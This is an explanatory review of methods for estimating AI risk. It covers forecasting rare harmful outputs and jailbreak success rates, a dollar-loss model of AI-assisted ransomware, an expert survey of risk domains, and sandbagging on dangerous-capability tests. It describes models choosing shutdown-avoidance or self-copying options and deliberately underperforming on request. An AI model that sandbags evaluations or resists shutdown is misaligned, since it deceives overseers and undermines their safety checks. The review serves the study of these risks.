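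Most of these tests used the probability that the model would produce one particular sentence, which a computer can calculate without generating any answers. But a model can give the same information in many other words. In a smaller and more realistic experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues generated at least 100 answers per query and counted those that contained a key term. The average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 1.5), compared with 0.47 (a factor of about three) when using the highest value in the test set. This experiment covered at most 10,000 queries and left out substances for which the model already failed often.

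The researchers also forecast misaligned actions, using 100,000 different system prompts (the instructions that a business gives a model before users arrive). Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions in which one option meant seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability that the model would choose the bad option were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. The advantage was much smaller on questions where no test prompt had pushed that probability above one half (0.14 compared with 0.18), which are the cases where a developer most needs a forecast. Multiple-choice answers may also poorly predict what a model does when it has real tools.

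None of the forecasts went further than about three orders of magnitude beyond the test set. Jones and colleagues argue that reaching billions of queries would take only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic chart. That seems optimistic, because going from 1,000 queries to a billion is six orders of magnitude, twice as far as anything they checked, and a slight bend in the line would cause a much larger error at that distance.

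### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Forecasts of this kind need elicitation probabilities, and measuring a very low one by brute force takes a huge number of answers. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) try to estimate how often one fixed input yields a harmful answer, using fewer answers than brute force requires.

They first showed that the question matters. They sent 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to five open-weight models. They compared 10,000 answers generated at an ordinary setting with the single answer a model gives when it always picks the most likely next word.

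| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one attempt | Requests with at least one harmful answer, 10,000 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Two models that scored the same on one attempt ended up ten points apart with repeated attempts. Nguyen and colleagues' finding from repeating requests to Llama 2 therefore also holds for newer open models.

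To avoid generating 10,000 answers per request, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, an old statistical technique for rare events. They alter a copy of the model so that it gives harmful answers more often, collect answers from the copy, and correct for the alteration by weighting each answer:

estimated rate = (1/k) × Σ [P(answer, original) ÷ P(answer, altered copy)] × h(answer)

Here k is the number of answers, and h is 1 if an automated judge calls the answer harmful and 0 if not. For example, if the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 times and the copy once in ten, each harmful answer from the copy counts as about 0.001. In 500 answers the copy gives about 50 harmful ones, so the estimate is 50 × 0.001 ÷ 500 = 0.0001, which matches the original's rate of one in 10,000. With 500 answers from the original, the tester would have a 95% chance of seeing no harmful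 ones.

In their experiments, the weighted estimates generally matched brute-force estimates based on 10,000 answers, but used 10 to 20 times fewer answers. The savings were similar for two everyday failures, hallucination and excessive agreement with the user, which they tested on two of the models with 20 leading questions each.

The brute-force figures are themselves uncertain at low rates. Ten harmful answers in 10,000 give an estimated rate of 0.1%, with a 95% interval of about 0.05% to 0.18%. The comparison also leaves out any request for which brute force found no harmful answers, so it doesn't confirm Angell and colleagues' lowest estimates, one of which is five in a trillion.

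The method requires access to the model's internals, which developers have for their own models but most outside testers don't have for commercial ones.

Their most important finding for risk estimates may be how much the wording matters. They had another model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each request, with no attempt to get round the safeguards. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated chance of a harmful answer rose from less than one in a million to 19% with the worst paraphrase. They checked the pattern by generating 100 answers to each of 100 requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the requests with the original wording and to 61% with the worst paraphrase. A precise estimate for one wording is therefore weak evidence of what will happen when thousands of people ask the same thing in their own words.

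To deal with this, Angell and colleagues also predict the worst case over unseen queries. If F(t) is the share of queries whose risk is at most t, then

P(at least one of n queries has a risk above t) = 1 − F(t)ⁿ

They estimated F from 30% of the paraphrases and predicted the risk for the other 70% well. But this is an easy test. The second set was little more than twice the size of the first, and because they split the paraphrases at random, nearly every query in the second set probably closely resembled one in the first.

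### Rates too low to check

Importance sampling can fail badly if the altered copy never produces the failure. The estimate will then probably be zero, as *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) warned when it addressed the related problem of rare inputs that trigger a given output. This zero means only that the search found nothing, though it could be mistaken for evidence of safety. One method in the paper avoids the problem by fitting a distribution to the model's internal activity and calculating the tail from that, but it requires an assumption about the distribution's shape.

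In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) tested such methods on very small models, for events with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Some estimators returned zero, and another tended to overestimate. Their new method usually did best under a scoring rule that weighted overestimates and underestimates about equally, but the method that overestimated could score best when underestimates were penalized heavily. They conclude that someone auditing for catastrophic risk may prefer an estimator that errs on the high side.

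*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) makes a good argument against relying on such a bias: an overestimate of unpredictable size isn't a dependable safety margin, and a developer can instead add a margin of known size to an accurate forecast. That is better when an accurate forecast exists. For events this rare, it often doesn't, and an estimate that is too high at least won't falsely reassure anyone.

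*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) takes importance sampling furthest. Its method trains the altered copy step by step and, unlike the method of Angell and colleagues, doesn't need examples of the failure to start with. The team tested it on more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, for which they had independent reference probabilities. For one family of events rarer than one in ten million, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, with training included. With 128 answers per estimate on the small model GPT-2, 95% of estimates for such events were typically within a factor of about 16 of the reference value, which is a good result at one in a billion. But the two models tested were small and old, and the team chose events that it could check, such as whether given words appear. A harmful action by a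 modern agent is much harder to define and verify.

### When users differ from the test set

Jones and colleagues assume that queries after release come from the same distribution as the test queries. They hope that past usage or a small trial release can provide a representative sample. Even then, the sample can miss a rare kind of query by chance. If one query in 10,000 belongs to a kind that makes the model fail one time in ten, a random test set of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing none of that kind. Among 100 million queries, about 10,000 will be of that kind and about 1,000 of those will cause failures, which a line fitted to the other queries would not predict.

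Schwarzer and Niekum found that the method's forecast of the worst case was too low for all 11 models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. They used real user prompts that a dataset had marked as toxic and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. In one example, which they chose to show a large error, a forecast for 2,050 prompts, based on 250 others, was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low.

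They trace the error to three sources. Random noise in the highest test scores usually makes the forecast too high. A bend in the tail can make it too high or too low, and a kind of query missing from the test set makes it too low. When they deliberately drew the test queries from a milder group than the later queries, the squared error rose from 3.08 to 13.83.

*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) gives reason to doubt that a small test set could reveal a bend in the line. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a model's input seemed to make the tail of its toxicity scores much heavier. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank by a factor of about 30, to almost nothing. Zhou recommends having at least 500 scores in the tail before drawing conclusions about its shape. Jones and colleagues fit only ten. They need fewer because they assume the shape instead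 of estimating it, but ten scores can't show whether the assumption is right. Zhou's results do lend the assumption some indirect support, since the toxicity scores had Gumbel-like tails after a transformation that removed their upper limit.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model until its failures become predictable. In a game where users try to extract a password, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and also made leaks far less likely. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version reduced the error by a factor of about three. The method needs safeguards, because it can make a model more predictable but also more dangerous. When they left out a constraint against raising risk and used the same split of the data throughout, the forecast improved, but the highest chance of a leak rose from about 11% to over 50%.

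Even a perfect sample of queries is not enough if the model recognises a test and behaves differently in it.

### When attackers adapt

Jones and colleagues tested only attackers who don't adapt, and they name adaptation as an open problem. An attacker who tries 25 wordings and keeps the one that works best is not drawing queries at random, and the paraphrase results show how effective that selection can be.

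Repeated attempts with a fixed method are easier to forecast. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, replace the single success rate in the standard formula for repeated attempts with a range of rates, because some requests are much easier to jailbreak than others. Their forecast is

success after N attempts ≈ 1 − (1 − success after n attempts) × (n/N)^α

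where α is lower when more of the requests are very hard to jailbreak. If 40% of requests succeed within 100 attempts and α is 0.3, about 70% succeed within 1,000. The standard formula, which gives every request the same chance, would predict 99.4%. Using 100 attempts per request, Feng and colleagues predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, against 12.04 for a naive baseline.

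They caution that the fitted numbers apply only to the chosen requests, attack and judge. If an attacker switches to a better attack after 200 failures, the chance of success follows a new curve. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability in live use and updating the forecast as it changes. That would probably catch gradual changes in how people use a model, but a newly published jailbreak could cause harm before the next update.

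### When agents act together

The formulas above treat failures as independent. If 1,000 agents each have a 0.1% chance of failing on any given day and fail independently, about one fails per day, and more than six almost never fail on the same day. But if the agents share messages and copy each other, they might all fail together on one day in 1,000 and not fail at all on the others. Each agent still fails on 0.1% of days, so testing single agents gives the same result in both cases, even though the second group could cause a disaster that the first almost never would.

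Importance sampling is difficult on long tasks, even with a single agent, because it multiplies a correction for every step, and Yang and colleagues note that small mismatches can build up. If the altered copy's probabilities differ from the original's by 10% in the same direction at each of 100 steps, the final weight differs from 1 by a factor of nearly 14,000. A few answers with very large weights can then dominate the estimate. Angell and colleagues tested only single answers from models that don't reason at length first. They describe how to extend the method to conversations, but this would require simulating realistically how users respond.

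### When the judge is wrong more often than the model

Automated judges disagree about which jailbreaks succeed, and when failures are rare, even a very accurate judge may greatly overestimate how often they occur. If a model gives one harmful answer in a million and a judge wrongly flags one safe answer in 1,000, then among a million answers the judge flags about 1,000 safe ones and one harmful one, which makes the measured rate about 1,000 times too high.

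Importance sampling doesn't solve this. In the earlier example, a harmful answer from the altered copy counted as 0.001, but an ordinary refusal would count as about 1 because both versions of the model give it often. One refusal wrongly flagged as harmful therefore counts as much as about 1,000 harmful answers.

As with the repeated requests to Llama 2, judging errors could account for some of the rise in harmful answers over 10,000 attempts. One false alarm per 10,000 safe answers would give a perfectly safe model about the same result as Qwen2.5-7B. The judge seems to have been more accurate than that, at least on Olmo's answers, because it flagged none of them for 82% of the requests. That implies an error rate of at most about one in 50,000 if the errors were spread evenly. Other models may phrase their refusals in ways that the judge more often mistakes for harmful answers.

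Angell and colleagues accept that judges are fallible and want better ones. In the meantime, people can read the flagged answers, since there are few of them, and discard the false alarms. They can't read the millions that the judge passed, so they will miss some harmful answers, and a capable model might produce harm that a judge doesn't recognise. But if the judge misses half the harmful answers at random, the estimate is half what it should be, a small error compared with the factor of 1,000 from false alarms.

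## From benchmark scores to expected losses: a model of AI-assisted cyberattacks

Even a good forecast of how often a model fails leaves out who would misuse it, how often they would try and how much the damage would cost. SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, has tried to estimate these factors for cyberattacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses an AI model's results on hacking tests to estimate an expected loss in dollars per year. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop paper, lists this work among the few publications that have become a foundation for modelling AI-enabled risks.

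### The attack and its stages

Each of the nine risk models combines one type of attacker, one type of target and one method. The attackers range from an amateur with a few days and up to $1,000 to spend to the top cyber unit of a leading state. Murray and colleagues chose combinations that were realistic, had often happened before and seemed likely to get worse with AI. The last criterion saves effort, but it means the nine scenarios can't show how much AI helps attackers in general.

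The scenario they studied most closely is ransomware. A gang of about ten people with $1 million breaks into a company with 75 to 250 employees, copies its data, encrypts its files and demands roughly $100,000. The expected loss from all such attacks is

expected yearly loss = number of gangs × attempts per gang × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

To estimate the chance of success, Murray and colleagues split the attack into stages, using a public catalogue of attackers' tactics called MITRE ATT&CK. They generally keep a stage only if failing it would stop the attack. If s₁ to sₙ are the stages, then

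P(success) = P(s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁) × … × P(sₙ | sₙ₋₁)

Each probability assumes that the attacker has completed the stage before it.

### The baseline without AI

The baseline is the loss that attackers would cause without useful help from AI. Murray and colleagues estimated it from security companies' statistics, government reports and past cases, and had an expert review it.

To estimate the number of gangs, they started with an assumed 700 ransomware affiliates, which are gangs or individuals who rent ransomware from a larger operator. They assumed that 200 of these are gangs of the right size, that 40% of those gangs attack companies of this size, that 40% of those both copy and encrypt data, and that 29% of those get in by the route in the scenario. That leaves about nine gangs, which they rounded to ten. Other plausible assumptions gave a low estimate of one gang and a high estimate of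 40.

They also calculated a gang's attempts per year in three ways, getting 150 from its working hours, 350 from its known successes, and 400 from the income needed to keep the gang together. They settled on 200, with a range of 75 to 500. The second and third calculations assume that about 10% of attempts succeed, and this success rate is also a factor in the model. If the true rate were 5%, the same number of known successes would imply twice as many attempts. An analyst who later corrected the success rate without updating the number of attempts would therefore introduce a new error.

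| Stage | Chance of success without AI |
| --- | --- |
| Getting into the network | 60% |
| Running the gang's software there | 50% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% |
| Spreading to other machines | 65% |
| Encrypting files and blocking recovery | 80% |

The chance of completing all five stages is only 11%, although none of them looks very difficult. About 30% of the victims then pay. Multiplying the most likely values gives roughly 220 successful attacks and 65 ransom payments a year.

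### Asking the experts

Nobody has data on how much better a gang would do with an AI model that solves half the tasks in a benchmark. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper, describes the usual remedy, which is to collect specialists' estimates in a structured way (expert elicitation).

Murray and colleagues used tasks from two benchmarks. Cybench consists of hacking puzzles, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. BountyBench uses real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. The experts imagined an AI model that could solve a given task and all the easier ones, then estimated the chance that a gang using it would succeed at each stage. They estimated the number of gangs, the number of attempts and the damage in the same way. For each estimate, they gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value,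 and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values.

The procedure was a version of the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, discuss their reasons and then answer again. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine took part. With ten factors and five tasks per benchmark, each expert had to give about 50 sets of estimates, so the human experts covered only the ransomware scenario for smaller companies. For the other eight scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered as five invented experts, such as a malware analyst, and one human specialist checked the results for implausible values.

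A real AI model's score is hard to convert into "this task and all the easier ones." OpenAI's Codex, running o3, solved five BountyBench tasks, which ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st out of 47 in difficulty. Murray and colleagues added up those ranks to get 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, so they treated Codex as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks. It had solved only two of those, plus three much harder ones. They rightly call the procedure imperfect, because the "current AI" in their results solves a different set of tasks from the real system.

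### A two-stage example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an attack has only two stages, getting in and encrypting the files. Two experts, Ana and Ben, estimate what would change if gangs had a certain AI model.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI (Ana) | With AI (Ben) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gangs | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 100 | 120 | 120 |
| Chance of getting in | 20% | 30% | 30% |
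| Chance of encrypting the files, once in | 50% | 60% | 50% |
| Damage per successful attack | $200,000 | $250,000 | $250,000 |
| Expected yearly loss | $20 million | $108 million | $45 million |

Ben thinks that AI will raise no factor by more than half, but his total still more than doubles because the increases multiply.

The real experts gave ranges as well as best guesses. To combine the ranges, Murray and colleagues put each scenario into a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables joined by arrows. Each variable has a probability distribution that depends on the variables whose arrows point to it. In these networks, the arrows run from the benchmark scores to the stages, the number of gangs, the attempts and the damage, and from those to the yearly loss.

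They then fit a curve to each expert's answer. For probabilities they use the beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1. For quantities they use a related curve, the PERT distribution, which runs from a minimum a to a maximum b, peaks at the most likely value m and has the mean

mean = (a + 4m + b) ÷ 6

Taking the baseline of one, ten and 40 gangs as a, m and b gives a mean of 13.5 gangs, which is higher than ten because the range extends much further above ten than below it. The same shortcut gives 229 attempts per gang, so the expected number of attacks is about 3,100 a year, compared with 2,000 from the most likely values. (The fitted limits are wider, since Murray and colleagues treat one and 40 as the 5th and 95th percentiles.) Multiplying best guesses therefore understates the expected loss when the ranges extend much further above those guesses than below them.

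The last step is a Monte Carlo simulation, or repeated random sampling. A computer draws one value from each curve and multiplies them. Using Ben's curves, it might first draw 13 gangs, 90 attempts, chances of 26% and 55%, and $310,000 in damage, for a loss of $51.9 million. The next draw might be 8 gangs, 140 attempts, chances of 33% and 48%, and $190,000 in damage, for a loss of $33.7 million. After thousands of draws, the analyst can sort the losses and find the average, the median and any percentile.

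In each draw, all the values come from one randomly chosen expert, because someone who expects more gangs may also expect them to be more successful. Half the draws would combine Ana's 20 gangs with her 60% chance of encryption. If the computer chose between the two experts separately for each value, only a quarter would, and the most expensive outcomes would look rarer than Ana believes.

The resulting curve shows how unsure the experts are about the *average* yearly loss, not how much losses vary from year to year. An attack that happens once in 50 years and costs $5 billion has an expected loss of $100 million a year. Experts who agreed on both figures would produce a narrow curve around $100 million, although no single year would cost that amount. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that decision-makers may prefer to know the chance that losses exceed a given amount, which would require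 modelling rare disasters separately.

### What the nine models found

Murray and colleagues compare the baseline with two levels of AI. The first is the state of the art in October 2025, represented by scores of 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. The second is a hypothetical AI that has mastered both benchmarks. They report each expected loss as a multiple of the baseline, with the range containing the middle half of the simulated values.

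AI at the 2025 level raised the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios, most
 for phishing by amateurs. AI that had mastered the benchmarks raised it further. No single factor explained the increase across the scenarios, though the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest factor. The results gave no clear sign that AI would help ransomware gangs move to larger companies.

The expected loss fell in two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies. One reason was that Claude, in its role as expert, judged that current AI tools could slow attackers down or mislead them. But at least some of the fall was an artefact of Claude's ranges, which were often narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's. Suppose Claude had estimated eight to 14 gangs with AI, most likely 11. The most likely value would be higher than the baseline's ten, but the mean would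 drop from 13.5 to 11, which would lower the expected loss.

The one scenario that both Claude and the human experts estimated gives the most reason to doubt the ranges. Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average and never more than 15% away, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. These gaps multiply, so the increase in total loss that the humans expected was much larger, in places more than ten times Claude's. The humans' average was also above the middle half of their own simulated values, so fewer than a quarter of those values were high enough to pull it up. The other eight scenarios rely on Claude alone, and if its estimates were similarly low there, those losses are underestimated.

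Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against basing decisions on the exact figures. The figures are also dated, because OpenAI released Astra almost a year after the cut-off. The hypothetical AI that has mastered both benchmarks may now be the more relevant case.

### Where jailbreaks, hallucination and sandbagging went

The misuse chain for Astra included the chance of getting past the safeguards. Murray and colleagues leave this factor out and assume that every attacker has full access to the AI's abilities, through either a jailbreak or an open-weight model with its safeguards removed. Their reason is that even leading models can still be jailbroken, and they suggest adding the factor as safeguards improve.

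A factor for safeguards, if included, should apply only to the increase in losses. In Ben's estimate, AI raises the yearly loss from $20 million to $45 million. If safeguards kept 90% of gangs from using the model, about a tenth of the $25 million increase would remain, for a total of about $22.5 million. Multiplying the whole $45 million by 0.1 would give $4.5 million, which would be right only if the gangs that couldn't use the model stopped their attacks altogether.

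Hallucination has no variable of its own, but it affects the experts' judgements. Claude expected little improvement partly because people would have to correct frequent errors and spend time checking an AI's output. Hallucination therefore lowers these risk estimates, as it could lower one for CBRN weapons. Claude might also have made up some of the reasons it gave, which could affect the estimates too.

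The network has no variable for sandbagging either. If an AI model failed the harder tasks on purpose, its score would be too low, and so would the network's estimates for the gangs, the stages and the damage. An analyst could allow for this by entering a range of possible scores instead of a single one, but someone would first have to estimate how likely it is that the model failed tasks on purpose.

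### What the benchmarks can't tell the experts

Some of the questions put to the experts had little to do with the benchmark they were shown. Many found it hard to infer from hacking puzzles whether a victim would pay, since payment depends on company policy and negotiation. The experts also disagreed about whether an AI that was good at hacking would be good at bargaining. Murray and colleagues found no suitable benchmark for social engineering (manipulating people to gain access). For such steps, the experts' answers are mostly general opinions about AI, though they appear in the results as responses to a test score.

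The quality of individual answers also varied. One expert gave the same estimate for every task. Another gave an estimate that was a third of the baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account. Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when they were far from the group's view, as they ought to. The correlation between distance from the group's view and width of range was 0.8 for one expert and only 0.08 for another, with an average of 0.38.

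The risk models also hold defences constant. If ransomware became five times as costly, companies would presumably spend more on backups and police would put more effort into catching gangs, but higher profits would also attract more criminals. Murray and colleagues left out defenders' reactions because they expect attackers to adopt AI sooner than defenders do. That reason is more convincing for the first few months than for later years.

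The data are also limited, because criminals don't publish their failures and victims often don't report attacks. The model treats each stage of an attack as either succeeding or failing. It can't account for attacks that nobody has thought of, and adding up its nine narrow scenarios doesn't give the total risk from cybercrime.

### Are explicit numbers worth having?

The best argument for quantitative estimates is that they show where people disagree. If Ana and Ben had only said "high" and "moderate", nobody would know why they differed. The table shows that Ana's expected loss is 2.4 times Ben's, with a factor of 2 coming from the number of gangs and a factor of 1.2 from the encryption stage. Since the number of gangs explains most of the difference, they should find out what keeps new gangs from forming instead of arguing about the AI's hacking skills.

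The real experts had much the same argument. Some thought that AI would bring in new gangs by making the technical work easier. Others replied that the main obstacle is getting a ransomware operator to accept you as a partner. One operator demanded a deposit of one bitcoin. Evidence could at least partly settle this question, which the experts would probably never have reached by debating the word "high".

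The first objection to explicit numbers is that they suggest false precision. The average of Ana's and Ben's figures, a loss of $76.5 million, looks like a measurement, but neither of them believes that figure.

Error that all the experts share is harder to fix. The nine experts started from the same baseline and presumably read many of the same industry reports. If the true number of gangs were 30 instead of ten, all their estimates could be three times too low and still agree closely. More random draws would smooth the curve without moving it closer to the truth. Murray and colleagues concede that all the experts might be far from the true value. Touzet and colleagues, some of whom also co-wrote the Murray paper, criticise published attempts to quantify risk for paying too little attention to how one event's probability depends on another's.

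A simpler alternative would be to give the experts a full description of the AI model and ask them to estimate the yearly damage directly. They could then allow for better defences, new criminals and anything else the formula omits. But two experts who answered "$50 million" might have different attacks in mind. Asking the same experts for both kinds of estimate would be useful, because a large gap between the two would show that the formula omits something they consider important.

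The results seem useful for deciding what to measure next, such as how gangs form or whether AI helps with negotiation, but they are still not a good basis for deciding whether to release a model.

### The MIT expert study

In 2026, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and elsewhere used expert judgement on a much larger scale. For their Delphi study, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts from universities, companies, governments and AI safety institutes assessed 24 risk domains, including discrimination, false information, cyberattacks and weapons, and environmental harm. For each domain, the experts divided their probability among five levels of severity, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5), taking into account ten kinds of harm, such as physical injury, financial loss and damage to democratic norms.

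Catastrophic harm could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or an intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the collapse of privacy. The experts judged the period from 2025 to 2030 under two assumptions. Under "business as usual", in which governments and organisations add no new measures against AI risks, 18 of the 24 domains had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe on average. Under "pragmatic mitigations", in which governments and organisations make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, five domains stayed above 10%, including dangerous capabilities and the domain that combines cyberattacks with weapons. All 24 stayed above 5%.

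These figures are alarming, but the definition of catastrophe is broad. Murray and colleagues cite estimates that cybercrime already costs hundreds of billions of dollars a year. If the true figure were $500 billion and AI raised it by 5%, the extra damage over five years would be $125 billion, enough to count as a catastrophe but hardly comparable to a million deaths. An average can also hide disagreement, since an average of 10% could mean that every expert said 10%, or that a fifth said 50% and the rest said zero.

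The domain figures don't combine into an overall probability either. If 18 catastrophes each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one would be

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%

If they always happened together, it would be 10%. It is hard to estimate where the true figure falls between these two because the domains overlap. For example, a race between AI developers might produce a dangerous capability that someone then uses in a cyberattack, and that single event would fall under three domains.

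Even so, the study is a useful check on which failure modes developers count. The experts placed false or misleading information among the five domains with the most severe expected harm. MIT defines this domain as errors that AI systems generate or spread inadvertently, which includes hallucination. The EU Code lets developers leave hallucination out of the formal estimate. Bias falls under two domains, discrimination and unequal performance. MIT mentions deception under dangerous capabilities and under AI pursuing its own goals. Jailbreaks and sandbagging are not separate domains, presumably because they matter through their effect on other risks.

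A developer can't use the MIT study to estimate how risky a particular model is, because the experts judged the effects of AI in general over several years. Their answers don't depend on any model's test scores, safeguards or number of users, so halving a model's jailbreak rate wouldn't change them. Estimates from the SaferAI method do depend on test scores, but its ransomware scenario covers only about ten gangs and one way of breaking in. A developer could use the MIT results to choose which scenarios to model, then apply a method like SaferAI's to those, though this would still require a reliable test score.

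## Sandbagging: what a low score on a dangerous-capability test proves

The cyber risk model and the capability tiers in the EU Code both take an AI model's scores on dangerous-capability tests as given. These tests check whether a model can, for example, find an unknown security flaw or work out why a virology experiment failed. A high score is fairly easy to interpret, because the model has the ability unless it cheated or had already seen the answers. A low score can have at least four causes.

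| Cause | Example | How testers can check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real inability | The model doesn't know enough chemistry | Try everything below and see whether the score stays low |
| Weak elicitation | The model could find the flaw, but testers gave it ten minutes and no tools | Improve the prompts, add tools and computing time, or train the model on the task |
| Refusal | The model declines a question about pathogens | Count refusals separately, or test a version without refusal training |
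| Sandbagging | The model works out the answer and deliberately gives a wrong one | Train it on the task, compare its other scores, read its reasoning |

Only real inability makes the model itself harmless. A refusal also lowers the risk, but only until somebody finds a jailbreak.

### Ruling out refusals and weak testing

Refusals are the easiest cause of a low score to identify, and they can determine whether a model scores above or below a warning threshold. One of the biology tests in the GPT-6 Astra system card has 60 multiple-choice questions on practical knowledge that people usually gain only by working in a laboratory. Astra got 38 right, or 63.33%, well below the expert baseline of 80% that OpenAI uses as a warning threshold. But it had refused 16 questions or answered them only in part. OpenAI counts all of these as correct to get an upper bound, which raises the score to 90% and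 leaves only six questions plainly wrong. SecureBio, which tested Astra separately, leaves refused questions out of its scores. Leaving out all 16 here would give Astra 38 right out of 44, or 86%, also above the threshold.

Counting every refusal as correct is a cautious assumption. Testers can avoid it by testing a "helpful-only" version of the model, which the developer has not trained to refuse. OpenAI did this for several tests of more advanced biological skills. On one, which asks how changes to a protein affect its function, the helpful-only version scored 0.35 and the ordinary version 0.40. Both scores are below the threshold of 0.60, so refusals don't explain the ordinary version's low score.

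Weak elicitation is harder to rule out because testers can always try something else. OpenAI calls its results a lower bound and says that more prompting, extra training, longer runs or different software could bring out more capability. Results also depend on the number of attempts. Irregular, a security company, gave Astra ten long hacking exercises. Astra's average success rate was 59%, but it solved nine of the ten at least once, which is the more relevant figure for an attacker who can keep trying.

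Training the model on the task is one of the stronger checks. If a few hundred worked examples raise a score from 20% to 80%, the model probably had most of the skill already, because so few examples are very unlikely to have taught it from scratch. This check can expose sandbagging as well as weak elicitation. With a very large number of examples, the result is ambiguous, since the training may have created the ability the testers were looking for.

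Testers can also compare a score with what they would expect from other models and tests. One of Astra's results looks odd by this standard. On a test of which proteins bind to a target, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6%, while Astra and its helpful-only version both scored zero. Each task had five candidates and one right answer, so picking one at random would succeed 20% of the time. The zeros may have an innocent explanation, because OpenAI didn't tell the models how many candidates were right, and a model that always named several, or none, could fail every task under strict scoring. OpenAI has retired the test because of other flaws, and its account of the test doesn't explain the drop. An assessor shouldn't count a result like this as evidence of inability without knowing its cause.

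### How much a low score should change the estimate

The 100-model example in the first section assumed that a model without a dangerous ability always fails the test. Real tests also give false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of new models are dangerous, that the test catches 90% of the dangerous ones when they don't sandbag, and that 5% of harmless models get a high score.

Of 1,000 models, 200 are dangerous and 20 of those get a low score. Of the 800 harmless ones, 760 get a low score. After a low score, the chance that the model is dangerous is

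20 ÷ (20 + 760) ≈ 2.6%

If dangerous models sometimes sandbag, more of them end up in the low-scoring group. With s as the share of dangerous models that sandbag, the number of dangerous models with a low score is

200 × [s + (1 − s) × 0.1]

| Dangerous models that sandbag | Dangerous models with a low score | Harmless models with a low score | Chance of danger after a low score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
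| None | 20 | 760 | 2.6% |
| 30% | 74 | 760 | 8.9% |
| All | 200 | 760 | 21% |

In the last row, the low score gives the testers no evidence of safety. The estimate rises slightly above the original 20% because the only models that still score high are harmless ones that set off false alarms.

Weak elicitation has the same effect. If no model sandbags but careless testers catch only half of the dangerous ones, a model that scores low still has an 11.6% chance of being dangerous, which is higher than with good testers and 30% sandbagging.

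More testing helps much less against sandbagging than against low scores that occur by chance. Suppose a model scores low on two such tests, and that failures without sandbagging are independent. If no model sandbags, the second low score reduces the chance that the model is dangerous from 2.6% to 0.3%. If 30% of dangerous models sandbag, and do so on both tests, the second score reduces that chance only from 8.9% to 7.8%.

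The hard part is choosing a value for s, because no existing test measures it.

### Scoring badly on request

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes an experiment on sandbagging with 18 models. The researchers first gave each model 200 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, to get its normal score. They then told the model to reach a particular score, using eight targets spread evenly between 0% and 100%. For the targets below the model's normal score, they calculated

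average gap = mean of |actual score − target score|

Suppose a model normally scores 80% and the researchers tell it to score 20%. If it then scores 25%, the gap between its score and the target is 5 points, and it has largely followed the instruction. If it still scores 80%, the gap is 60 points and it has ignored the instruction. A small gap therefore means the model can lower its score to a requested level.

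| Model | Normal score | Average gap (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 80.0% | 11.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.5% | 13.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning first | 90.5% | 13.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, answering directly | 86.0% | 37.2 |
| QwQ-32b | 90.0% | 55.8 |

DeepSeek-V3 came closest to its targets, while QwQ-32b's gap is about what one would expect from a model that ignored them.

The lab also turned its results into a safety score, with a "yellow line", or early-warning level, at 0.4. It reports that almost all the models scored above the line, with a few, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, close to it. This is hard to check because the printed formula can't produce a score below about 0.85 and gives more obedient models a *higher* safety score. The lab presumably used a different formula. It also says in one place that certain closed models combine high capability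 with minimal sandbagging, and in another that closed models are notably more susceptible. In its figures, the average gap was about 27 points for closed models and 35 for open ones, but the ranges overlap widely.

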